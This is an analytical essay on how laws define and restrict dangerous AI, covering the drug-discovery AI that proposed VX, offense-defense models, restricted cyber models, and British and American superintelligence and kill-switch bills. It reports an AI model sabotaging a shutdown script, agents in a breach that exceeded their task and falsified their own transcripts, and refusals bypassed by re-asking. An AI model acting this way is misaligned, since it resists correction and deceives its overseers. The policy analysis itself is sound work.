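An exercise by Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company, is strong evidence that an AI system with one peaceful job can be unsafe. A law could avoid the word "defensive" by favouring narrow systems in general, but it would rest on the assumption that such systems are safe.

Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute that protects the country against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, helps run a conference on new science and arms control. In 2021 the organisers invited the company to explain how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. The company's researchers, who had spent decades using computers to improve health, said they had never considered the question.

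Their software searches for new molecules by generating candidates and scoring them. A candidate gains points for predicted useful effects on the body and loses points for predicted toxicity. The search then concentrates on the kinds of molecule that score well. For the exercise, the researchers made predicted toxicity add points instead. The software proposed 40,000 highly toxic molecules, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). The run took less than six hours, and the output included the nerve agent VX, a few salt-sized grains of which can kill a person, and new molecules that the software predicted to be even more toxic.

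*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of computational drug design, rightly concludes that the researchers demonstrated how easily someone can redirect such a search and how productive it then is. They did not show that any of the new molecules would work as a weapon. Nobody made or tested one, so their toxicity is only a prediction. The appearance of VX suggests that the search was heading in the right direction, but it doesn't establish that the new molecules are stable, that a chemist could make them, or that anyone could spread them.

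Brackmann and colleagues, who work at Spiez Laboratory and ETH Zurich, add that a poisoner would find a traditional nerve agent easier to make, since chemists already know how to make those and have published some of the methods. They also point out that the chemical weapons treaty would still cover a new molecule used as a weapon. However, a supplier who checks orders only against a list of known agents might not recognise a new one.

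The software was a narrow tool before and after the change, able only to propose molecules and not to act on anything. Reversing the scoring changed neither its breadth nor its autonomy, so a rule based on those two properties would have treated both versions the same. The exercise also shows that a maker's purpose does little to constrain a system once somebody else can edit it. King's College London reports that the researchers recommended offering such models through an online interface, with code and data available only on request. This would in effect replace the purpose test with a user test. The researchers also wanted a hotline for reporting anyone developing toxic molecules for non-medical purposes, and better ethical training for students.

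### Rules for biological design tools

The same problem arises with biological design tools, models that help scientists design or evaluate proteins, genes and other biological parts. Lawmakers have made little progress in regulating them. The American compute threshold for biological models ended when Biden's executive order was revoked, and nothing equivalent seems to have replaced it. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes the governance implications as still being worked out.

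Rules for general models mostly don't cover these tools. The genome model in the earlier calculation is well below both California's compute threshold and the European one for systemic risk, so the European Code of Practice would not require its developer to consider biological weapons. A chatbot that can discuss virology may therefore face closer scrutiny than a model that generates DNA sequences.

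American policy has put more weight on a later step, the manufacture of DNA. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. Screening has an advantage over regulating models, because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone and a supplier can refuse to make it. But suppliers have to recognise which sequences are dangerous, and a good design tool might propose some that don't resemble any known threat. Controls on chemicals were weaker in 2022, when Urbina and colleagues described commercial synthesis as poorly regulated, with few if any checks on new toxic molecules.

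Developers have also tried to make the models themselves safer. The Evo 2 team left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data so that the model would be bad at designing them. This is an attempt to pass the design test, but it also makes the model less useful to vaccine researchers who study those viruses. Because the team published the weights, somebody else could undo the exclusion by training the model on the missing viruses.

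### More investment can help attackers first

The effect test depends on who gains from a tool rather than what the tool is for. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, give the most precise account of why who gains may change over time. They examine how the balance between attack and defence changes when both sides invest more.

Their example from computing is the "zero-day", a software flaw that an attacker knows about and the people responsible for the software do not. Attackers and defenders search the same software. If the defenders find a flaw, they can patch it, meaning that they change the software to remove it. If only the attacker finds it, the attacker can exploit it. In their simplest model, the number of zero-days the attacker can expect to hold is:

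E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

N is the number of flaws in the software. A and D are the attacker's and defenders' efforts, measured so that one unit of effort finds one flaw. The first part of the formula is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of all flaws that the defenders miss. The model assumes that each side finds flaws at random and independently of the other, that nobody introduces new flaws, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort.

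The third column shows the formula's results for ten flaws and equal effort on both sides. The last column changes one assumption, explained below.

| Effort on each side | Share of flaws defenders miss | Zero-days for the attacker | Usable flaws if defenders patch only half of what they find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 | 5 |

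When both sides search very little, they rarely find the same flaws, so extra effort gives the attacker more to exploit. Once each side can find more than half the flaws, defenders have found so many that the attacker has trouble finding one they missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They also find it in ground invasions, where a defending army leaves gaps in its line until it is large enough to cover the whole front.

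An attacker needs two units of effort to expect one zero-day if defenders invest five units, and ten if defenders invest nine.

The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued earlier that defensive searching achieves little, because attackers are unlikely to rediscover the particular flaws that defenders find. The model's results support his conclusion when both sides have found only a tiny share of the flaws, but contradict it when the defenders come close to finding all of them. The dispute is therefore partly about how many flaws there are, which nobody knows.

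Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the model to automated tools for finding flaws, which raise the efforts of both attackers and defenders. They consider the short-term result ambiguous. More searching may help attackers at first, but if both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours defenders. In the long run, defenders should win if their tools can find most of the flaws in their systems faster than programmers introduce new ones.

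In the model, a flaw is harmless once defenders have found it, but in practice somebody still has to write a patch, and every user has to install it. Patching takes 491 days on average in health care and 60 to 90 days in other sectors, according to Jennifer Roberts of the American health research agency ARPA-H, cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA’s $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. If half of the flaws defenders have found are still unpatched at any time, the attacker's supply of usable flaws rises all the way to five and never reaches the turning point, as the last column of the table shows. On these figures, better flaw-finding would harm hospitals unless they also patched faster.

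Not every kind of defence improves with scale, even in theory. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that a ship's defence against missiles probably does not. If the ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting, a quarter of the missiles get through. An attack by ten missiles then produces 2.5 hits on average, and an attack by twenty produces five, even though the ship fires twice as many interceptors. The interceptors are clearly defensive in purpose, yet proportional growth on both sides favours the attacker. Legislators therefore could not safely assume that the effect test gives the same answer for every protective technology.

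### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran a two-year contest to test whether AI could find and repair software flaws without human help. For the final, in 2025, the organisers planted flaws in real open-source software, and seven teams' systems searched more than 54 million lines of code. The scoring favoured quick, correct patches, so a system that only found flaws would have done badly.

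DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43. In the semi-final a year earlier, the systems had found 37% and patched 25%. In the final, they took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11.

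DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a "task" could be any scored success, such as proving that a flaw exists or assessing a report of one, so $152 is not the average cost of a repair. The teams spent about $359,000 in all, or roughly $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. That is too high as an estimate of what one user would pay, because seven teams were working on the same flaws. The presentation also shows that all 11 patches for real flaws were for Java programs. The systems patched none of the six real flaws in C, the language of much of the world's operating systems and network equipment.

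After the contest, DARPA paid finalists to use their systems on important open-source projects, and by March 2026 the systems had found 83 flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

This is good evidence that AI can speed up repair as well as discovery. However, the systems were not narrow AI in the usual sense. The teams built specialised scaffolds around general language models, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for using their models. DARPA arranged for all seven systems to become open source so that as many defenders as possible could use them. The systems pass the purpose test, but this deliberate openness means they fail the user test, because attackers can download them too, although attackers will have no use for the part that writes patches.

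### Models reserved for defenders

Since then developers have built models that are much better at finding flaws, and have restricted access to them. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model similar to its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic held it back because it was so good at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare.

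The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing to prevent AI-driven cyberattacks*. Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available.

HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, one of the partners, found about 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla, another partner, patched 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found in a comparable scan. Anthropic scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and flagged more than 6,000 serious flaws.

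Mozilla thinks AI could eventually end the era of zero-days, according to HotHardware. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model allows for that, but the Firefox figures suggest that defenders had been far from the point where the model predicts they would gain the advantage. If earlier searches had already found most of the flaws, a better AI model should have found only a few more. It would be more encouraging if a stronger AI model scanned Firefox next year and found almost nothing.

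Repair is now the slow step. When Anthropic published its technical account of Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws it had found, according to Mostly Serious, a web agency. That was very early, and part of the delay was unavoidable, since people have to check each report before they change software that millions of others use. Until they finish, the list of unpatched flaws is valuable to attackers, so the partners have to keep it secret.

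OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement. Its ordinary safeguards had been blocking many legitimate requests from security staff, so in August 2026 it released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol, to vetted defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Under the plan in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company would release its next model, GPT-6 Astra, broadly but at first limit its most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers. It would later extend those abilities for defensive work through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

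Astra solved nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems, so it is hardly narrow. It is not designed as a tool either, because OpenAI sells it to run as an agent. The slogan would therefore restrict it for both its breadth and its autonomy, yet OpenAI offers it to electric utilities and security firms as protection. In practice, whether the strongest protective systems are restricted depends on who is using them.

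### Who counts as a defender

Restricting access has advantages over publishing the weights. A developer who runs the model on its own computers can monitor requests, improve the safeguards, ban a customer or withdraw the model, whereas a purpose test gives no such control after the sale.

Vetting is still a weak basis for trust, because it establishes who a customer is more easily than what the customer will do. An employee of an approved company can misuse an account, and a thief can steal one. A security firm that tests clients' networks by attacking them with permission needs the same abilities that a criminal wants. Some organisations both defend and attack. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers with full access to Astra's hacking abilities include the American government. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, which exploited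 four zero-days in Windows.

Outsiders also cannot check the choices. Fortune reports that OpenAI declined to name the organisations it had approved, and that it regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. This gives it a commercial reason to define "defender" generously for large customers, and less reason to seek out volunteers who maintain a small program that thousands of hospitals depend on. Glasswing reached some of these maintainers through the Linux Foundation, and OpenAI is widening access through a partner programme that includes Cloudflare, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*.

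Restricted release also conflicts with Buterin's version of defensive acceleration (d/acc), which is meant to avoid central control, because two companies decide who may defend themselves with the best tools. DARPA's open-source systems fit his principle much better, but attackers can use them too. For a tool as dangerous as Mythos Preview, it does not seem possible to avoid central control and also keep the tool from attackers.

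A law could make the user test more objective by relying on authorisation. In most countries, whether probing a computer is a security test or a crime already depends largely on whether the owner agreed to it. A provider could require customers to prove that they control a network before the model probes it, instead of judging whether they are defenders. This would not work for open-source software, which anyone may lawfully study and which contains many of the most important flaws.

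Vetting users does not restrain a model that acts against its user's wishes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in the July breach belonged to OpenAI, which would have passed any vetting scheme. Restricting access deals with misuse by people, and developers have to deal separately with a general agent that goes beyond its task.

### How long the head start lasts

Restricting a model to defenders also loses its value when attackers can get an equally good one elsewhere. The most likely source is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how far these models trail the best closed ones.

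AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those suited to an expert with more than ten years' experience. It also tested the models in simulated company networks. In one, a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open-weight model in the study was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. It matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on the short tasks, and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, in the simulated networks. In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

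The open models' safeguards did little to stop AISI. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got round this by asking again. Cost is no obstacle either. At advertised prices, a long run in a simulated network cost about $85 with the older Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model, though DeepSeek's model made less progress.

The simulated networks had no staff defending them and no penalty for setting off alarms, so these results overstate the danger in that respect. They may also understate it, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models.

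AISI warns against assuming that an open model will match Mythos Preview within four to seven months of its announcement, which would mean between August and November 2026. The closed models that open ones had matched all came out before Mythos Preview, which was one of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had measured. A later test supports this caution. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, beat GLM-5.2 but performed significantly below the newest closed models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 could not complete the hardest levels of a test based on real flaws in the Chrome browser, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. The head start with Mythos Preview may therefore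 last longer than seven months, but there is no good reason to expect it to last for years.

Whether that is enough time depends on the defender. An organisation that patches in 60 to 90 days could finish patching within a four-month head start. A hospital that takes the average 491 days would remain exposed for nine months to a year after attackers had caught up. Finding more flaws will not shorten that wait, so a developer that wants to protect hospitals should help pay for installing patches, and should decide when to widen access partly by how many users have installed them.

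## How bills define the systems they would forbid

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Aguirre co-founded, published the Statement on Superintelligence, a one-sentence petition. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The signatories include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited researchers in the field.

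The statement's short introduction praises innovative AI tools and contrasts them with superintelligence, which it describes as able to significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This is clear enough for a petition, but a court would need to know which tasks count, how large a margin is significant and who measures it. The conditions for lifting the ban are equally vague because the statement names nobody to decide when scientists agree. The 2026 bills are attempts to turn the demand into law, and they define superintelligence in quite different ways.

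### The British definition

The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped write the British bill, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Sobel presented the bill on 8 September 2026. The version before Parliament may differ in detail from the draft in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, but the definition of superintelligence that Pinsent Masons quotes is almost identical to the draft's.

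The draft defines superintelligence by outcome. An AI system qualifies if it can seriously damage the United Kingdom's security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not mention intelligence, breadth or comparison with people.

This has an advantage over a technical definition. The American figure for "high-performance computers" went out of date because it was a proxy for the underlying concern, whereas the draft defines systems by the concern itself. A developer could not avoid the draft's definition by training a model differently or using less compute.

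But some of the verbs describe much harder feats than others. No existing AI could neutralise the British army. Circumventing the police is much easier, and a hacking agent that damaged the electricity grid and evaded detectives might arguably meet the definition already. A drone swarm that could defeat British forces would also meet it, even if the swarm were a narrow system that could only fight.

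Sobel has also proposed an amendment to create a British kill switch, and its definition is stricter. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes it as covering systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system would have to be capable of doing all three autonomously.

### Precursors in the British draft

The outcome definition would be almost useless by itself, because inspectors could hardly test whether a system can overpower the state. The draft therefore also regulates precursors, which it divides into resources, skills and accelerants:

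- Resources are measurable inputs. The government must list compute as one, and it can require large suppliers to record who their customers are, how much compute each receives and, as far as they know, what it is for.
- Skills are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. The government must list hacking, harmful manipulation of people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons.
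- Accelerants are goals that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The government must list automated AI research.

The draft counts a skill only if the system can exercise it "independently", which includes cases where a person merely carries out the system's directions. If a teenager who knows nothing about computers asks a chatbot how to break into a school's network and types whatever commands it suggests, the chatbot would have the hacking skill even though it has no tools. An expert who chose the target and the method and used the chatbot to look up details would keep meaningful control, so that exchange would not count. This is a sensible way to treat tools because it depends on who makes the decisions.

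The draft is much harder on defensive systems. Take a developer that trains a model to break into practice networks so that hospitals can use it to find their own weaknesses:

1. Breaking into networks without meaningful human direction is a listed skill.
2. Training designed to improve a listed skill materially counts as an activity designed to facilitate the development of superintelligence.
3. Intentionally engaging in such an activity is the bill's main offence.
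4. An intention to produce "benefits of any kind" is not a defence.

The draft therefore rejects the purpose test outright. It also has no exemption for models that only vetted defenders can use, and it binds the Crown, so government laboratories would have to comply too.

The maximum sentence for an individual is life imprisonment. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus a daily fine if the offence continues. For a company with a turnover of £20 billion, that means up to £2 billion, plus about £2.7 million a day.

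The developer of a general-purpose model such as Mythos Preview might say that it never intended the model to be good at hacking. The draft covers such cases with a recklessness standard. If a developer's work materially improves a listed skill, the court presumes a substantial risk that the work could lead to superintelligence. The prosecution would still have to show that the developer failed to consider the risk properly, or went ahead when a reasonable developer would not have.

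The ban on automated AI research carries the same penalties and could affect narrow systems. It applies when an AI system shapes the aims, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage. A security company's engineers could lawfully build a malware filter, but the company might commit an offence if it left a coding agent to design, train and test the same harmless filter overnight. The company could avoid this by having an engineer approve each stage, which would take far less work than approving every command.

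### What the British draft leaves lawful

Under the draft, a system is lawful unless a prohibition covers it, and most systems are not covered. The draft does not list permitted systems or expressly exempt narrow ones. A laboratory could train a protein-structure predictor, and a bank could train a model to detect fraud, because neither is meant to improve a listed skill. Existing chatbots could stay on sale because the deployment offence covers only superintelligence itself. But even if a developer had broken no rule, the government could order it to restrict or stop using a system whose skills the government considered dangerous. The order could last six months and be renewed.

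The draft also requires developers to take precautions, such as filtering training data and not rewarding a model for behaviour that builds a listed skill. The burden must be proportionate to the risk that a developer's work will improve those skills, so makers of narrow systems should have little to do. A vaccine laboratory might find it harder to comply, because the data it needs may also help a model design a pathogen.

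LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) had proposed AISI as the regulator. The draft instead gives the powers to the Home Secretary, who could delegate them to another public authority.

*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government will not support the ban but is exploring narrower measures against national security risks. This continues its earlier position. Asked in November 2025 about powers over superintelligent AI, Baroness Lloyd of Effra said that existing rules apply to AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A month later another minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" and that AISI was gathering evidence on the risks (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

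Parliament scheduled the second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, for 13 November 2026. Private members' bills very rarely become law without government support, so the draft matters more as a model for later legislation. Sobel says over 125 parliamentarians support ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful systems, but that call is broader than this bill's wording.

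### "Match or exceed" and "exceeds"

Sanders and Casar define the AI they would ban by comparing it with people. They announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it three weeks later, and their description of the ban varies across three documents. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary from the day of the announcement, gives a formal definition. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders the same day, describes the ban more loosely. The release of 23 September, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, changes the description again.

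| Document | Comparison with people | Other ways to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, 3 September | Can "match or exceed" them across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or can easily be modified to do so | Can plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity |
| Release, 3 September | Surpasses human intelligence | Can overthrow governments, or has dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands |
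| Release, 23 September | "Exceeds" them "across most domains" | Can destroy or disempower humanity |

A model could be legal under one definition and illegal under the other. Suppose a regulator tests a model in 20 fields, and it does better than people in eight, equally well in six and worse in six. The summary of 3 September would ban the model because it matches or exceeds people in 14 fields, which is surely a broad range, but the later wording would not, because it exceeds them in only eight, which is not most.

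Neither definition specifies which people to compare a model with, so the result also depends on whom the regulator chooses. If the regulator chose average adults instead of experts, the same model might do better in 15 fields and fall under both definitions.

Because of the word "match", the ban as summarized on 3 September would have covered artificial general intelligence under the name of superintelligence, and probably a model already on the market. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that same day. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the ban would have applied to Astra. It might also cover a chatbot that needs only a scaffold to reach the same level, because a developer can easily add one.

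The later wording would probably not cover Astra for now, because it applies only to systems that outperform people in most fields, and leading models are still uneven. Neither wording covers AlphaFold, which outperforms people at only one task.

The looser release of 3 September could cover even earlier models. In 2025 Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down during tests. Read literally, the release would have made o3 illegal, although few people would call it superintelligent. The other two documents leave the ability to resist shutdown out of the definition and give a new federal department the job of supervising its removal.

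All three versions also contain an outcome test like the British one. That test does not depend on breadth, so a narrow system able to disempower humanity by itself could in principle qualify.

### The American precursors and the pause

The American bill also bans systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to give "uplift" in designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more advanced AI without human input.

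Read broadly, these characteristics would cover many existing systems. The agents in the July breach falsified parts of their own transcripts, which looks like deception. A coding agent with access to its own scaffold can change how it works. Narrow systems may also be covered, because the drug-discovery software that proposed VX could give real help with chemical weapons. How many systems the precursor ban covers will depend on how much help, deception or self-modification the final text requires. With no minimum level, it would cover far more systems than the ban on superintelligence it is supposed to support.

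The bill would separately pause advanced AI development until the new department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. The Standard reports that the House version defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and lets the department's secretary adjust the figure every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not yet on the market. Afterwards, developers would have to submit plans before starting and get federal approval before deploying.

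The EU presumes systemic risk at the same figure, but a European developer that reaches it only takes on extra duties, whereas the American developer would have to stop.

Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully about medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call. But neither the summary of 3 September nor the release of 23 September lists an exemption for narrow or protective systems. Most narrow systems would fall outside the pause only because they need little compute. AlphaFold used less than a thousandth of the threshold. The genome model from the earlier calculation, at 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is also below it, but a successor trained with five times as much compute would not be.

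The ban on modification might also hinder defenders. If a covered chatbot started giving dangerous medical advice, engineers would usually repair it with more training, which the pause would seem to forbid. It would also have prevented OpenAI from fine-tuning an existing model for hospital security teams. Allowing repairs would require an exception and a way to stop developers from calling ordinary upgrades repairs.

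Penalties include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty" for companies, which could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit assets connected with the violation, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Both versions of the bill went to committee. They faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The sponsors wanted Democrats to make the bill a priority if they won both chambers in the November elections. Democrats won both, but it is not yet clear what they will do about AI (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

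S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill that would set up a federal testing programme, sets the threshold for an advanced system at 10²⁶ operations, according to the bill text from the U.S. Congress. Its definition of superintelligence includes both superhuman performance and long-term autonomous operation, according to CongressDocket's summary. This makes it closer to Aguirre's triple intersection than the Sanders and Casar definition is.

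In March 2026, Sanders proposed a much blunter measure, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. The bill avoids having to define dangerous AI, but it would slow the development of protein predictors as well as general agents, because a data centre can train both.

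### Requiring a way to stop

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to be able to suspend accounts, cut off users and shut a system down completely, but it would not ban any kind of AI. The Department of Homeland Security could order a response that fits the threat, from slowing a model to stopping it.

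The bill would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from those systems, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). A company that ignored an emergency order could have to pay up to $20 million a day. Covered companies would also have to report certain incidents and preserve records, including the model's weights, so that investigators could work out what happened.

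A company can check these tests in its own accounts, which is much easier than judging whether its model matches human cognition. But $100 million is not a fixed amount of training. Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second:

($100 million ÷ $2 per hour) × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about seven times the threshold for the American pause. If the price of computation halved, the same money would buy 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. As prices fell, the bill would stop covering models of a given size unless Congress lowered the dollar figure.

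A switch also helps only if somebody knows when to use it. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders points out that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the July breach, after the attack was over. The switch also would not work on a copy of the weights on somebody else's computers. It would still have helped in July if OpenAI had noticed the breach sooner, because the agents stayed on computers the company controlled.

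Lawmakers can support a kill switch requirement without agreeing on what superintelligence is, which seems to make it easier to win support. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supports the Kill Switch Act but declined to endorse the Sanders and Casar ban, calling for a "more measured approach". ControlAI supports both the switch and its own ban. A switch can complement a ban by limiting the harm from systems that the ban fails to prevent or does not cover.

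### Calling all AI "super intelligence"

In September 2026 President Trump said that he had directed his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, because he thought the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Common Dreams reports that he seemed unaware of the new term's technical meaning. Under his usage, "super intelligence" would include narrow defensive systems, such as the malware filter on a company's mail server.

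This would not by itself change what a statute forbids, because Congress writes its own definitions and courts apply them, but mistakes could still arise elsewhere. If an agency's guidance used "super intelligence" for every AI product it bought, a supplier might reasonably wonder whether the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act applied to its spam filter. Two governments could also sign an agreement to restrict "super intelligence" and mean different systems. Drafters can avoid most of these mistakes by defining the term in every document and translation rather than relying on its ordinary meaning.

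### Whether developers can know in advance

A corporate lawyer who has worked for multinational technology companies and wants such bans to succeed objects to defining the forbidden system by its result. Once a law passes, the developer's lawyers look for ways around its wording. If it forbids anything that could lead to human extinction, they can truthfully say nobody has shown that their next model will. The developer cannot know before training whether the model would be illegal, and the clearest proof that it was would be the disaster the law was meant to prevent.

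Vagueness is a serious objection to a criminal law. European human rights law, for example, requires offences to be clear enough for people to foresee what conduct they forbid. Vague wording could also deter careful developers from harmless work without stopping reckless ones who have good lawyers.

Supporters can reply that precursors and thresholds supply the missing test. A compute threshold does this best. By the earlier formula, training a language model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so its developer would know before renting any chips that the American pause applied. A draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group, also relies on compute thresholds.

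Under the British draft, prosecutors could also charge a developer for recklessly taking the risk, even if no superintelligence ever existed. An individual employee would have a defence if they showed that they did not intend to contribute to the offence, could not reasonably have known about it, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

But most of the British precursors are not defined numerically. An improvement in hacking is "material" if an expert in AI evaluation would consider it meaningful, and experts may disagree. The government may set tests and thresholds by regulation, but test results would not be conclusive, so a developer could pass every official test and still face prosecution.

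The timing makes this worse, because the offences would take effect three months after the bill became law, while the government would have six months to create the scheme that lets developers report accidents without fear of prosecution. A developer that discovered an unexpected jump in its system's hacking ability in the fourth month might have good reason not to report it.

Precise tests can also measure things that have little to do with the danger. The American assault weapons ban of 1994 limited new magazines to ten rounds, which anyone could count. It also identified banned rifles partly by features such as bayonet mounts, so manufacturers removed those features and kept selling very similar rifles. The magazine limit plausibly affected how many people an attacker could shoot before reloading, but a bayonet mount had almost no bearing on that. Training compute is more like magazine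 size, since more of it usually produces a more capable model, but it is a poor measure of the danger from a small model that an expert has trained to design toxins.

The objection therefore suggests a better way to write a ban, but it does not defeat the case for one. Whether developers must notify the government before training should depend on a number they can calculate. Whether a particular system has to stop should then depend on published tests of dangerous abilities. The outcome definition could state the law's purpose and guide the regulator when it updates the tests. Prison sentences should depend on whether someone broke a clear order or hid evidence, not on whether they correctly guessed what a future model could do to the army.

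### The seven systems under the bills

The 2025 statement would forbid none of the seven test systems, because none outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The table applies the bills to these systems, using the British draft and the American definition of 23 September, together with the precursor characteristics. It assumes that the chatbot, the coding agent and the hacking model all run on a leading model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP and $100 million to train, and that the developer earns over $500 million a year from it. Under the Kill Switch Act, "caught" means only that the developer must be able to shut the system down.

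The genome model would have cost about $3 million to train at the chip prices above. It is a hard case for both bans because it could help with a biological weapon but needs a scientist to direct the work. The gun may not count as AI under the British draft, which covers only systems that adapt in ways their developers did not fully specify.

| System | British draft | American ban | American pause | Kill Switch Act |
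|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Not caught: has no listed skill | Probably not caught, unless it gives enough help with weapons design | Not caught: far below 10²⁵ | Not caught: too cheap to train |
| Genome language model | Unclear: could help design a pathogen, but a scientist directs it | Unclear: depends how much "uplift" is enough | Not caught: below 10²⁵ | Not caught: too cheap to train |
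| Malware filter | Not caught: only blocks files | Not caught: has no listed characteristic | Not caught: far below 10²⁵ | Not caught: too cheap to train |
| Ship's gun | Probably not caught: follows rules that engineers wrote | Not caught: performs one task | Not caught: needs little or no training | Not caught: needs little or no training |
| Chatbot without tools | Unclear: could direct an unskilled person through an attack | Unclear: may deceive people | Caught: above 10²⁵, though an existing version could stay on sale | Caught: passes the cost and revenue tests |
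| Coding agent | Unclear: depends on its hacking skill and whether it does AI research unsupervised | Unclear: may be able to modify itself | Caught, on the same terms as the chatbot | Caught: passes the cost and revenue tests |
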